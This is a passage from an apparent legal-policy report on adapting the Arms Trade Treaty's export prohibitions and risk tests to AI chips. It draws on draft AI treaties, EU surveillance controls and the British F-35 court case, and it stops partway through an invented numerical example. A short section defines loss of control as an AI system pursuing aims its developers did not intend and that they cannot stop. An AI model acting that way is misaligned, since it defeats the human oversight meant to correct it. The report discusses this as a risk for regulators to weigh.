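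The November 2026 rule avoids this difficulty because it is based on where customers are headquartered and how much computing power they get. A cloud company can check both far more easily than it can find out what a model is for.

### The example order and a ministry's data centre

In the example order for 10,000 chips, nothing suggests that the local firms and universities, with 60% of the capacity, intend any crime. The official can investigate the AI developer that would rent 25%, and might discover that its parent company sells language models to the restricted state's army for planning supplies. That would be a reason for concern, but armies have many lawful uses for such models, and knowing about the sale would not amount to knowing of a war crime.

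The remaining 15% is harder to assess. A duty to seek information would require the official to ask who the resellers' customers are, but some of those customers have not signed up yet. Constructive knowledge would not help either, because it covers only what someone could find out, and there is no record to examine for a model that has not been trained.

Article 6(3) narrows the test further by requiring use "in the commission of" a crime, while Article 7 also covers use that would "facilitate" a violation. If the developer trains a model on the chips and an army later runs a copy of it on other machines to choose targets, a government could argue that the exported chips were not used in the attack.

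The order would therefore pass the actual-knowledge test, the Red Cross formula and probably the Control Arms checklist. Nearly every order from a commercial cloud company would pass too. A drafter could lower the threshold from "would" to "could", but the prohibition would then also cover orders from hospitals and universities.

The result changes if the buyer is an interior ministry that wants all 10,000 chips for its own data centre. Suppose UN investigators have found that the ministry's police combine face recognition with phone records to identify members of an ethnic minority, and hold them in large numbers without trial. In its tender, the ministry asks for enough computing power to extend the system to two more provinces. One identified body controls the whole facility, it has stated the purpose, and the detentions are already under way. The chips would run the software that identifies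 the victims. The official would have substantial grounds to believe that the chips would be used for persecution, and very likely actual knowledge.

Similar facts could justify refusing chips to a military unit or to a contractor building a data centre for a security service. The European Union's controls on surveillance technology also address this kind of customer. However, the ministry could avoid the test by renting from a commercial cloud company in its own country, because the official who licensed that company's chips might not have known of the ministry's plans. Nor would the rental count as a transfer under the definition proposed in the previous section, which covers only customers from another state.

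### Borrowing a prohibition from a treaty on AI

Article 6(2) offers a way around the problem of unknown uses, because it takes its content from other treaties. If states concluded a treaty on AI, that treaty's bans would automatically apply to chip export decisions by every state that joined both it and the Arms Trade Treaty. If the AI treaty banned exports to data centres that weren't on a register of inspected sites, an official could check the register instead of predicting how a chip would be used.

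Article 6(2) applies only if the *transfer* would breach an obligation. An AI treaty that only forbade its parties to train very large models at home would not stop them from selling chips to somebody who did so abroad. A general duty not to assist forbidden training would cover such a sale, but officials would again have to know the buyer's plans. To avoid this, the treaty would have to restrict the supply of chips directly, as two recent proposals do.

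#### Only to monitored facilities

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks would probably destroy humanity if companies built it with anything like present methods. Their agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require inspectors' approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

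A separate article would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility that the state has declared and that inspectors can monitor. States would give 14 days' notice of chip transfers and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body. There would be a presumption of approval for sales to parties and of denial for sales to anyone else.

The example order is 625 times the size limit for an undeclared facility, so the official would ask whether the cloud company's data centre was on the register and whether the technical body had approved the shipment. If either answer was no, Article 6(2) would require refusal, whoever the customers were.

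Officials could not use the training ban to decide which exports to refuse. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions for 16 chips, all 10,000 chips would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 28 hours, and the developer's 2,500 would reach it in less than five days. Almost any large data centre could therefore break the ban, and an official can't tell from an order form whether it will. Inspectors would have to check for violations after delivery.

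Verification is a serious obstacle. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research and development. This is a bigger problem for the limit on training than for the requirement to declare facilities. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. Small undeclared sites would remain a problem, because developers are getting better at training one model across several locations.

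The limits would also become stricter over time. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, so the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then be monitoring home computers. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which Scher and colleagues concede is controversial and normally a bad idea.

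Even the starting limit would stop companies from training many ordinary commercial models. Training DeepSeek's V3, for example, took about three times the permitted number of operations. The United States and China would govern the agreement and each hold a veto, which other states may see as unequal treatment. The authors accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They think governments would find it if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of extinction would be far higher than the risks they tolerate elsewhere.

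The draft was also written to prevent a particular danger, the creation of superintelligence. It would let the interior ministry described above run existing surveillance software in a declared data centre, as long as nobody trained a forbidden model there. It focuses on training partly because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have become far stronger since then, so a treaty written today would probably also need to control how people run them, which is harder to monitor.

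#### Only to states that regulate AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a less drastic agreement. It is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes exports of nuclear material conditional on that agency's safeguards. A new international AI agency would set standards for the most advanced AI and check whether states complied. Members of a "Secure Chips Agreement" would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to states that the agency had not found compliant.

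An official would need to know only which country the chips were going to and whether that country had passed the agency's assessment. If the cloud company's country had not passed, Article 6(2) would block the example order. The agency could reassess a state that changed its rules, so the ban would not be permanent.

The agreement would also need only a few exporters to take part, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the main steps in making advanced chips. A registry could start with reports from six companies. Taiwan cannot easily join a multilateral treaty, but it already considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

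Belfield recognises several drawbacks. The agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need fewer chips. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could seem to divide the world unfairly into states that are allowed a dangerous technology and states that are not. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent losing access, and China could regard the agreement as hostile. Belfield replies that American export controls already create the incentives for evasion, and that the agreement would at least give excluded states a way to regain access.

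That reply assumes the controls will last. Belfield expected them to continue for the foreseeable future because both American parties supported them, but the Trump administration has since allowed sales of some advanced chips that had been restricted. It also revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the main examples of AI regulation the proposal builds on. The United States, the largest exporting state, might have to write new rules before it could demand them from its customers.

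Judging whole countries is also crude. It would block large shipments to a university in a state without approved rules, yet allow a reseller in an approved state to serve unchecked customers unless the agency's standards covered cloud services. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues targets the actual risk more precisely because it tracks chips to a particular building. Belfield's proposal would require less work from inspectors, and states could introduce it in stages, starting with serial numbers and a chip register.

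### Possible wording

Repeating in a chip treaty a ban that an AI treaty already contains would oblige officials to check the ban before they issue a licence, and it would also cover transit and brokering. States could also conclude the chip treaty first, and its prohibitions would grow as they joined other agreements, without any need to amend it. Even so, the prohibition would depend mainly on the AI treaty.

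The wording below is a proposal and no such rule is in force:

> A party shall not authorise a transfer of AI chips if (1) the transfer would breach its obligations under measures the UN Security Council has adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter; (2) the transfer would breach its obligations under another international agreement, in particular one that restricts the supply of AI chips to declared facilities or to states that comply with agreed safeguards; or (3) at the time of authorisation, the party has substantial grounds to believe that an identified end user would use the chips in the commission of genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. In applying (3), the party shall consider the information it holds, information it can reasonably obtain, and any warning about that end user from another party or a UN body. If a military, police or intelligence body will use more than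 half of a facility's computing capacity, directly or through a contractor, the party shall seek information about that body's conduct before deciding.

Paragraph 3 adopts the Red Cross standard but requires an identified end user, so that a general suspicion about what AI might do cannot block ordinary trade. The warnings are based on the American practice of putting exporters on notice, but must concern a particular user. The one-half threshold in paragraph 4 is arbitrary. A security service could rent 49% to avoid the special inquiry, but the prohibition in paragraph 3 would still apply to it.

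Article 6(2) would adapt best to chips, provided that states first agree on an AI treaty that restricts supply. Article 6(1) needs less rewriting than Article 6(2) but would rarely apply outside North Korea, and Article 6(3) would mainly stop sales to known abusers that have their own data centres. Without an AI treaty, none of these prohibitions would block the example order, and the official would have to assess its risks under Article 7.

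## Article 7: which harms count and how closely chips must be linked to them

If Article 6 does not prohibit an export, Article 7 requires an official to assess it. The official considers how the arms would affect peace and security, and whether someone could use them to "commit or facilitate" serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism offences or organised crime. At this step the official only identifies risks. Article 7(3) separately sets how great a risk must be to require refusal.

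### The harms on the treaty's list

Article 7's question about peace and security can count in favour of an export. *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Beijer 2021), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that older export criteria tended to list only reasons to refuse. In practice, most governments also considered reasons to approve, such as a commitment to an ally or a military imbalance that the sale would correct. *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic 2019) takes "peace and security" to include human welfare as well as the security of states. On that reading, chips for a hospital or a weather service would contribute to peace and security, and almost every large order includes some customer of this kind.

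Whether a violation is "serious" depends on its gravity and on the harm to the victims. The states that explained their practice for the Voluntary Guide gave examples such as torture, enforced disappearance, unlawful killing, rape and arbitrary detention. They did not list surveillance, but their lists were not meant to be complete. If a police force uses a data centre to find dissidents and then locks them up without trial, the clearest violation is the detention, and the chips are relevant because they facilitate it.

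Article 7(4) shows that drafters can single out a harm for special attention, in this case gender-based violence and violence against women and children. Many such acts already count as serious violations of human rights law, so the provision mainly ensures that officials look for them. The Harvard clinic calls the treaty the first to link arms exports explicitly to gender-based violence. Even so, in March 2026 delegations told the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation that reliable data linking arms transfers to such violence were still hard to find. The group has proposed a flowchart to guide officials through the assessment.

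The same paragraph would do little if copied for chips. Many states include acts that cause mental harm in their definition of gender-based violence, so fake sexual images of a real woman could count in the worst cases. Anyone with a single gaming card can make such images, so examining orders for thousands of data-centre chips would not prevent them.

### What "facilitate" means

Twenty states, the European Union and three non-governmental organisations explained their reading of the treaty's key terms to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation. Some states ask whether the arms would make a violation easier, which arms can do merely by being present and frightening people into submission. Others ask whether the arms would make a "significant contribution". This phrase comes from the UN International Law Commission's commentary on when a state shares responsibility for another's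 wrongdoing, under which the help need not be essential to the wrongful act. One state looks to the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which punishes people who help with a crime, for example by providing the means, in order to facilitate it.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic argues for the widest reading of "facilitate", which is "to make easier". It rejects standards borrowed from the law on complicity for the same reason Control Arms gives under Article 6, that they assign blame after the event. Under the Clinic's reading, arms can facilitate a violation from one or more steps away. For example, soldiers may use rifles to round people up and then kill them by other means, or guards may use armoured vehicles to drive detainees to a prison where rape is common.

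States also disagree about how close the causal link must be. Some say they must consider the indirect effects of the arms they export, but the treaty doesn't settle the point. Beijer explains that exporting states wanted to keep the right to interpret the text themselves, so each decides what counts as facilitation.

The choice of reading matters more for chips than for vehicles. Mere presence is irrelevant, because a processor in a distant building does not intimidate people into surrendering. "To make easier" would cover far too much, including translation models and search engines that make an interrogator's work easier. "Significant contribution" is the most useful of these readings because the official must assess how much the chips would add to what the user could already do. A police force with enough computing power to search its whole photograph archive gains little from another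 hundred chips, but one that can search only the capital's archive may gain a great deal from a thousand.

### Judging the buyer and the goods

In practice, most states assess both the recipient country's general record on human rights, humanitarian law, terrorism, organised crime and gender, and the particular equipment, buyer and expected use. They predict the buyer's future conduct mainly from its past conduct. Beijer adds that the assessment under the treaty is about how a given type of arms could affect the situation in a country, so a poor national record doesn't by itself determine whether an export is allowed. For example, a state might refuse to sell riot guns to a country's violent police force but still sell its navy a minesweeper.

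The country's record is as easy to check for chips as for rifles. Assessing the particular export is harder, because chips have no typical use and the buyer is often a cloud company that will rent them out. Without that assessment, the words "could be used to" would cover every shipment, because the same chips could serve a bank or help somebody model a nerve agent.

Suppose the AI developer in the example order rents its 2,500 chips, and a year later a cyberattack shuts down a hospital. The export led to the attack only if the developer used the chips in a training run, the run produced a capable model, someone copied the model, the copy reached a hostile user, and that user attacked the hospital with it.

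Before the export, the official can check the number of chips, the data centre's address and who owns the companies. For evidence about the training run, the official has the developer's stated plans and its earlier models. The model does not exist yet, and even the developer will have to test it to learn some of what it can do. The official can find out whether the developer usually publishes its weights, which would make copying certain, and perhaps how well it protects any weights it keeps private. The official will normally have no evidence about the eventual user or the attack, unless the developer already works for that user.

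Multiplying estimates along the chain does not help much. Suppose the official puts the chance of a dangerous model at 30%, the chance that a hostile user then obtains it at 20%, and the chance that this user carries out a serious attack at 10%. The product is 0.6%. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere between 1 in 4,500 and about 1 in 6, and an official could use that range to defend either approval or refusal.

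Other uses involve far fewer steps between the export and any harm. An interior ministry can buy chips to run its existing face-recognition software without anyone having to train or leak a model. Because the buyer is also the user, evidence about its conduct helps in assessing the likely harm.

### Five candidate harms

State surveillance and repression are the easiest harms for an official to assess in advance. The buyer may have described the system in a public tender, and UN investigators or journalists may have documented how its police use the results. Police also use the same software to find missing children and murder suspects, so the official has to consider both the technology and the courts and laws that restrain the police. The official will have much less evidence if a ministry rents computing power instead of buying chips.

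Weapons programmes also leave evidence, though more of it is secret. Intelligence agencies track weapons laboratories and their suppliers for years, and export officials have long experience with such buyers. EU law already allows controls on unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to a military end use in a state under an arms embargo. In the Czech Republic, an exporter needs a licence as soon as it has "grounds for suspecting" such a use (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

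A chip treaty would have to specify which weapons it covers, because every state with an army develops weapons and most of that work is lawful. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are the clearest candidates, since existing treaties ban them for most states. Even if the treaty covered only these, an export official could assess the risk from a known laboratory much better than the risk from a small group that plans to use someone else's AI model for help with a pathogen.

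Article 7 already covers some serious cyberattacks. Disabling a hospital's computers during a war can be a serious violation of humanitarian law, and a ransomware gang may commit offences under the UN convention on organised crime. An official will usually have evidence of this risk only if the buyer is a military or intelligence unit with a record of such attacks, or a company that works for one. Most attackers would not need an order of 10,000 chips, because a server or two can run a strong published model. Refusing the order would therefore seldom prevent an individual attack, although many chips would let an attacker pursue many targets at once.

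Training beyond an agreed limit breaches a rule meant to prevent harm, and the official can at least calculate whether the chips make that possible. The developer's 2,500 chips could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues within five days. To exceed a limit of 10²⁶, the level at which the revoked American Executive Order 14110 required developers to report, the same chips would need about 15 months at full speed, which real training runs seldom reach. The official would also have to know what other chips the developer has.

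Such a calculation shows what a customer could do, but the official would also need evidence of what the customer plans to do. Including this harm in an export assessment would still fill a gap. If an AI treaty limited training but did not mention the supply of chips, Article 6(2) might not apply to a sale, whereas the official could count the risk in an assessment like the one in Article 7.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. Some researchers consider this the gravest danger, while others think it remote. A licensing official cannot settle that dispute, and no evidence could show whether a model will stay under control before anyone has trained it. But the official can check whether the developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders inspect them and has a working plan for shutting them down.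 A chip treaty could follow Article 7(4) by requiring officials to take these practices into account without asking them to estimate the probability of disaster.

### The EU control on surveillance exports

The nearest law in force is Article 5 of EU Regulation 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation. This "catch-all" control can apply to goods that are on no control list, and it covers civilian technology because of the human rights harm the technology may cause. The goods must be "specially designed" to covertly surveil people through data from information and telecommunication systems. The harms it covers are internal repression and serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law.

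An exporter needs a licence if a national authority tells it that its goods "are or may be intended", wholly or partly, for one of these uses. If the exporter is itself "aware" of such an intended use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

The European Commission published guidance for exporters in October 2024, after member states had approved it in the Council. That guidance, *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (Council of the European Union, 2024), explains that "aware" means positive knowledge of the intended misuse. A mere possibility, or a theoretical risk with no basis in the facts of the case, is not enough. But the exporter must examine the product, the buyer and the destination for warning signs, such as advertising that promotes covert surveillance, reports that others have misused a similar product, or a buyer's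 obvious ties to a government with a record of repression.

This test avoids the problem with "could be used to" because it requires evidence of an intended use. It also excludes AI chips, because "specially designed" means that the product was designed mainly for covert surveillance, and general-purpose processors are not. The Council of the European Union does mention advanced integrated circuits among the parts that let interception systems work on a mass scale, and accepts that a camera network combined with AI could qualify as a whole. However, SIPRI understands the control to cover a component only if the component itself is specially designed for covert surveillance. Article 5 would therefore probably not apply to an interior ministry's order for 10,000 ordinary AI chips, however bad the ministry's record.

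SIPRI found in October 2024 that use of the catch-all had been "limited to date" even for surveillance products, probably because exporters did not know how to apply it. For example, face recognition software that analyses stored video could be covered, but most street cameras are in plain view, so it is hard to call the surveillance covert. Businesses had asked for worked examples, but the final guidelines contain none.

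The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024. Member states issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials that year, compared with 330 and 20 in 2023. Three types of listed product account for 297 of the 320 applications. If each application was counted only once, at most 23 concerned other items, including unlisted products under Article 5.

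Critics mostly object to how governments apply the rules. Human Rights Watch's *European Union Surveillance Technology Sold to Rights Violators* (2026) accuses the EU of failing to stop exports to governments with well-documented histories of spying on activists and journalists. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) describes official records from 2018 to 2023 of licences for the company Circles to export surveillance technology to countries including Azerbaijan and Bahrain. Quartz (2026) reports that Polish records show a transfer of interception technology to Rwanda in 2023.

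The Bulgarian records begin before the 2021 Regulation, so they are not all evidence against it. They do show that officials can approve an application for a product even when its use is obvious, which a better list of harms would not have prevented. Outsiders also struggle to check such decisions because, as Human Rights Watch (2026) complains, the Commission and member states often withhold details as trade secrets or for national security. The Commission was due to begin an evaluation of the Regulation in September 2026.

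### A broad list or a short one

The main argument for a broad list is that nobody can foresee how people will use chips over the years they run. A treaty that names five harms may miss the one that matters most by the time the chips are in use. SIPRI makes a similar point about control lists, which fall behind where technology changes quickly. Some supporters of the EU reform therefore regarded the catch-all as indispensable, according to GRIP (2022), a Belgian research group on peace and security. A broad list would also keep chips in line with other exports, so that a state would have to consider war crimes before equipping an army's data centre, as it must before selling a pistol.

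Supporters of a short list can point to the same European law. GRIP reports that the catch-all was among the most disputed parts of the reform, and exporters later hardly used it. A company or official who does not know what to look for will probably either ignore the rule or apply it to everyone. Vague harms also give governments an excuse to block a commercial rival's order on humanitarian grounds, although Article 7 requires an objective and non-discriminatory assessment. Each additional harm also gives licensing offices more work, and states told the ATT working group that they already struggle to get reliable information for the current assessment.

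There is more reason to leave out harms that an official could only guess at than violations of humanitarian and human rights law, which states already assess for every arms export. A chip treaty could keep those two broad categories, add a few specific harms and apply a strict causal test to all of them. The parties could add other harms later if they learned how to find evidence of them.

### Possible wording

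The following wording is a proposal:

> Before authorising an export of AI chips, a party shall assess the potential that an identified end user would use them to commit or facilitate (a) a serious violation of international humanitarian law or human rights law, including arbitrary detention that relies on surveillance; (b) the development of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in breach of international law; (c) a cyberattack that endangers life or disables an essential public service; or (d) the training of an AI model beyond a limit the parties have agreed. A use facilitates a harm if it contributes significantly to that harm, even if other computers carry out the final act. The party shall rely on specific information about the end user's conduct, customers or plans, not on the general capabilities of AI chips. Acts by people who obtain a model from the end user count only if the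 end user works for them or has specific reason to expect those acts. If an end user could exceed the agreed training limit within a year, the party shall take into account whether the end user follows agreed standards for keeping AI systems under human control. "End user" includes any customer that will rent more than 26 billion TPP-hours a year.

The rental figure is the one proposed above for large-scale remote access, and equals about 190 H100s running all year. With this threshold, officials don't have to investigate small rentals, such as a student renting a chip for an afternoon. The drawback of the limit on acts by later users is that the assessment would ignore crimes strangers commit with a published model, unless the developer had specific reason to expect them. Without that limit, officials would have to answer for every possible user of every published model.

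Under this test, the local firms and universities in the example order raise no identified risk. The official would check any that planned to rent more than the threshold and find ordinary businesses and research groups.

The developer needs closer study because its parent company sells the restricted state's army language models for planning supplies. On the Harvard clinic's reading, better supply planning might facilitate any violation the army commits. The proposed test instead requires a significant contribution. The contribution would be significant if UN investigators had found that the army was starving a besieged town and the developer planned to use the chips to improve the software used to supply the siege, but not if the software only ordered boots and fuel for barracks at home. The developer would also have to meet the agreed safety standards if the training limit were 10²⁴ operations.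 If the limit were 10²⁶, it would not have to meet them unless it had other chips, because its share of this order could not reach that limit within a year.

The official can identify no harm from the resellers' 1,500 chips, because the resellers' customers are not yet known and the official has no specific information about them. This is a weakness in the proposal, since a cloud company could pass the assessment more easily by knowing less about who rents its chips. To fix it, the exporting state would have to demand the customers' names or set licence conditions on who may rent the capacity, as a longer list of harms would not help.

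## Article 7: how great a risk requires refusal

Once an official has identified a risk and considered ways to reduce it, Article 7(3) requires refusal if there is an "overriding risk" of any of the harms listed in Article 7(1). The treaty does not specify how great a risk must be to count as overriding. This is a bigger problem for chips, because a typical order is mostly for ordinary use but carries a small chance of serious harm.

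### How states read the term

When states explained for the Voluntary Guide how they interpret "overriding risk", the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation recorded "substantial risk", "clear risk" and "high" potential among their answers. Some states ask whether the harm is "very likely" or "more likely than not" even after mitigating measures. Others call a risk overriding if they cannot mitigate it sufficiently, or at all. A few states use "reasonable suspicion". Vestner's survey of national practice for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *Prohibitions and Export Assessment* (2019), describes this as a somewhat lower threshold. States rarely define any of these terms.

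Only "more likely than not" implies a numerical threshold, a probability above 50%. "Clear" can describe the strength of the evidence as well as the size of the risk. If engineers found a 3% chance that a dam would burst next year, most people would call that a clear risk, and many would call it substantial, but nobody would call it likely. The reading based on mitigation needs a further standard for how much risk may remain, because measures seldom remove it entirely.

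Two governments have publicly stated how they interpret "overriding" risk. When the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 2 April 2013, New Zealand announced that it would treat "overriding" as "substantial", a standard it already knew well. Switzerland, according to Vestner, takes the term to mean that the harm is more likely than not. Such statements are rare and do not bind other parties. New Zealand could therefore refuse an order with a 20% chance of contributing to a massacre while Switzerland approved it, even if both applied the treaty in good faith.

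The European Union's threshold for refusal is "clear risk", set out in Common Position 2008/944/CFSP, a binding set of eight criteria for arms exports. The EU revised the Common Position and its non-binding explanatory guide in 2025. In March 2026 Michal Karczmarz, who chairs the EU's working group on arms exports, described the revised system to the treaty's parties. According to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, member states base refusals on evidence about the recipient's past conduct, current conditions and foreseeable developments. They consult each other about refusals and record them in a confidential database. Each state still makes its own decision, but an exporter that one member state has refused cannot easily get a licence from another that is unaware of the refusal.

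EU states generally told the working group that their "clear risk" standard broadly matches the treaty's "overriding risk". The match was incomplete when Vestner examined it in 2019, because the Common Position then required members only to consider a buyer country's record on terrorism and organised crime, whereas Article 7(3) requires refusal if the risk of such offences is overriding.

### What the other language versions add

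The treaty's six language versions are equally authentic. At the adoption debate, Liechtenstein's representative, Stefan Barriga, called the English term "somewhat vague" because it might let exporters consider factors other than the probability of harm. In his translation, the French text refers to a "preponderant" risk, the Spanish to a "manifest" risk and the Russian to a "significant" one. Liechtenstein concluded that only the harms listed in Article 7(1) count and that nothing else may offset them.

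Lee, in *In ATT Garbage Time, Liechtenstein Parses Versions, Consensus is a Feeling?*, quotes a clarification that Barriga sent later that day. In it, Barriga argues that the clearer and narrower terms should prevail over the English term, and cites Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs treaties in several languages.

Article 33 gives this argument only partial support. It presumes that a term has the same meaning in every authentic text. If ordinary interpretation leaves a difference, it requires the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose, which is not the same as preferring the clearest text. The French word is also less helpful than Liechtenstein suggested. *Prépondérant* comes from the Latin for weighing, and in French a chairman's casting vote is a *voix prépondérante*, a vote that outweighs the others. The French text,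 like the English, can therefore support balancing harms against benefits.

The Spanish and Russian texts fit Liechtenstein's view better, since a risk can be manifest or significant without outweighing anything, but neither text sets a percentage. Barriga accepted that somebody would still have to reconcile the French, Spanish and Russian terms, though the differences seemed small. They are small when a risk is both large and obvious, but not for a 3% chance of a catastrophe, which could well be significant without being preponderant in the sense of more likely than not.

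### A degree of likelihood or a balance

These translations reflect a dispute about the kind of test Article 7(3) sets. On one view, "overriding" sets a degree of likelihood, and the official refuses any export whose risk reaches it. On the other, the official weighs the possible harm against the good the export would do for peace and security, and refuses only if the harm is greater.

Supporters of weighing start from the ordinary meaning of "overriding" in English. An overriding risk must override something, and the only candidate in the text is the contribution to peace and security that Article 7(1)(a) requires officials to assess. There would seem to be little reason to assess that contribution if it could never affect the decision. Vestner also regards weighing as the literal reading of Article 7(3).

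Supporters of a likelihood test point out that Article 7(3) refers to an overriding risk of "any of the negative consequences" and does not mention benefits. A serious violation of humanitarian law is one such consequence, so on this reading an official who finds an overriding risk of it must refuse the export, whatever its benefits. The official still considers the export's contribution to peace and security, but only when judging under Article 7(1)(a) whether it would undermine them. Air-defence missiles, for example, may deter an attack but also alarm a neighbour. A favourable finding on peace and security does not offset an overriding risk of a serious violation under Article 7(1)(b). This reading also fits the treaty's aim of reducing human suffering.

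The English wording favours weighing harms against benefits, while the structure of Article 7(3) and the Spanish and Russian texts favour a test of how likely the harm is. National practice does not settle the question. Vestner found that many governments claim to apply an absolute threshold such as "clear" or "high" risk, but their laws only require officials to "consider" or "take into account" some of the harms. Such laws let governments balance those harms against benefits without admitting it.

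Even on the weighing view, the text allows a state to count only peace and security in an export's favour. This limit is weaker than it looks, because international law does not define "peace and security" and a government can include its own national security. Vestner reports that at least two states generally prohibit arms exports but make exceptions for special foreign or security policy interests, including maintaining a national defence industry. Other states openly consider commercial interests. A party may add grounds for refusal because the treaty sets only a minimum, but it cannot use an extra ground for approval to justify an export that Article 7(3) forbids.

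Exporting states would be strongly tempted to read "peace and security" broadly when assessing chips. Governments already describe leadership in AI as a matter of national security, and large orders help pay for the next generation of chips, so a state could claim a security benefit from almost every sale.

### The British case on F-35 parts

A British court heard arguments for both readings in 2025. On 2 September 2024 the British government had suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use in military operations in Gaza. The International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful* puts the number of licences at 30. The Foreign Secretary had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law in Gaza. Britain's own export criteria forbid a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the goods might be used in a serious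 violation, and the Foreign Secretary advised that this was "the only conclusion available".

The government made an exception for parts of the F-35, a combat aircraft that eight partner countries build and maintain together. Britain is the second-largest supplier, after the United States, and the only source of many critical parts. Some parts go to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and others to a shared international pool of spares. Israel, a customer of the programme, can draw on the pool. Officials told ministers that the government could stop direct shipments to Israel, and the exception did not in principle cover parts that could be identified as going there. But officials generally could not tell who would end up using the parts in the pool.

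The Defence Secretary advised that Britain could not stop licensing parts for Israel's use without disrupting the whole F-35 programme, and that even a brief disruption would have a "profound impact on international peace and security", weakening NATO's defences against Russia and American confidence in Britain. GDN Online's *Court rejects NGO's challenge over F-35 parts to Israel* reports the court as saying that the minister faced a "blunt choice" between accepting the exception and leaving the programme.

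Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception. Its lawyers argued that Article 7 prohibits any transfer that is more likely than not to result in a serious violation. The government argued that Article 7 calls for weighing the good and bad consequences listed in its first paragraph. It said that leaving the programme would have caused immediate damage, whereas the use of British parts in a violation was uncertain, and that Israel did not depend on F-35s to continue the war.

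In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (30 June 2025), the High Court set out both readings and declined to choose between them. Parliament has not made the Arms Trade Treaty part of British law, and a British court can normally interpret such a treaty only if it needs to do so to settle a question of domestic law. Al-Haq argued that there was such a question because the government promises in its published criteria to respect the treaty. The judges answered that the minister had taken the decision on F-35 parts outside those criteria, as an exceptional measure. They also held that judgments about national security and foreign relations belong to ministers who answer to Parliament.

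The court did rule on points of domestic law. It found that the government had reasoned rationally, that there was no realistic prospect of persuading the other partners to stop supplying Israel, and that the minister had good reason to depart from the usual policy. It therefore refused permission for a judicial review. Campaigners also took the Dutch government to court over F-35 parts.

Al-Haq had also complained that ministers described the harmful effects of suspension in detail but never assessed how many violations might occur or how grave they might be. In *Al-Haq v SSBT* (12 November 2025), the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal and accepted that ministers did not need to measure that risk. A minister could rationally conclude that the need to keep supplying the pool would outweigh the risk, however large it was. An appeal judge had noted earlier that the government did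 not claim this would be true in every imaginable case.

Campaigners argue that this exception could justify any export. According to the Campaign Against Arms Trade's statement *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal regarding arms licences* (2025), the government "can give no upper limit" to the crimes it would tolerate. This is a fair criticism of how the exception was justified. A state that has not estimated the harm from its exports cannot know when that harm would outweigh its reasons for exporting. If a chip treaty allowed states to weigh harm against other interests, it should at least require the exporting state to record how much harm it expects and how much would change its decision.

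The case has limited authority on the meaning of "overriding risk". Al-Haq stressed afterwards that the courts had found only that they could not decide whether the exception was compatible with international law. The Court of Appeal also said that lawyers should not normally cite a refusal of permission as precedent. The case is better evidence of how a government can behave. Britain applied a "clear risk" threshold to most of its exports to Israel and found that the threshold was met, but it relied on weighing the risk against other considerations when applying the threshold would have had very serious consequences.

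### Pooled parts and shared chips

F-35 parts that Britain exports to the international pool have no fixed final user when they leave the country, and neither do AI chips exported to a commercial data centre. An official cannot hold back only the chips that the AI developer in the example order would use, just as British officials could not hold back only the spares that Israel would draw. In both cases, refusing the export would also hurt everyone else who depends on the shared stock.

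The comparison also shows that pooling can make an exception easier to justify, because a refusal does more damage when more countries rely on the shared supply. A government that equipped a large data centre for several allies could later argue that it must keep supplying the site whatever one of them did. An exporting state should therefore ask who may draw on a pool before joining it.

A cloud company can close one customer's account with little effect on the others, whereas the F-35 partners could not exclude Israel without a collective decision that Britain had no realistic hope of obtaining. An official considering the example order therefore seldom faces the British minister's all-or-nothing choice, because the exporting state can approve the chips on condition that the developer does not use them. If a government justifies the export by the needs of hospitals and universities that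 use the data centre, it should have to explain why it could not serve them without also serving the dangerous customer.

Chips are also harder to follow because computing time leaves nothing behind except what the customer made with it, whereas a spare part that Israel draws from the pool leaves a record and gives the air force one more part. If the developer trains a model before anyone closes its account, the developer can take the model away.

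### An example with invented numbers

Some invented figures show how much depends on the choice of test. Suppose the example order has a 3% chance of contributing to a serious harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and power stations across a country. Suppose also that the harm would cost $50 billion, counting deaths as well as damage, and that the order would bring $0.4 billion in benefits.

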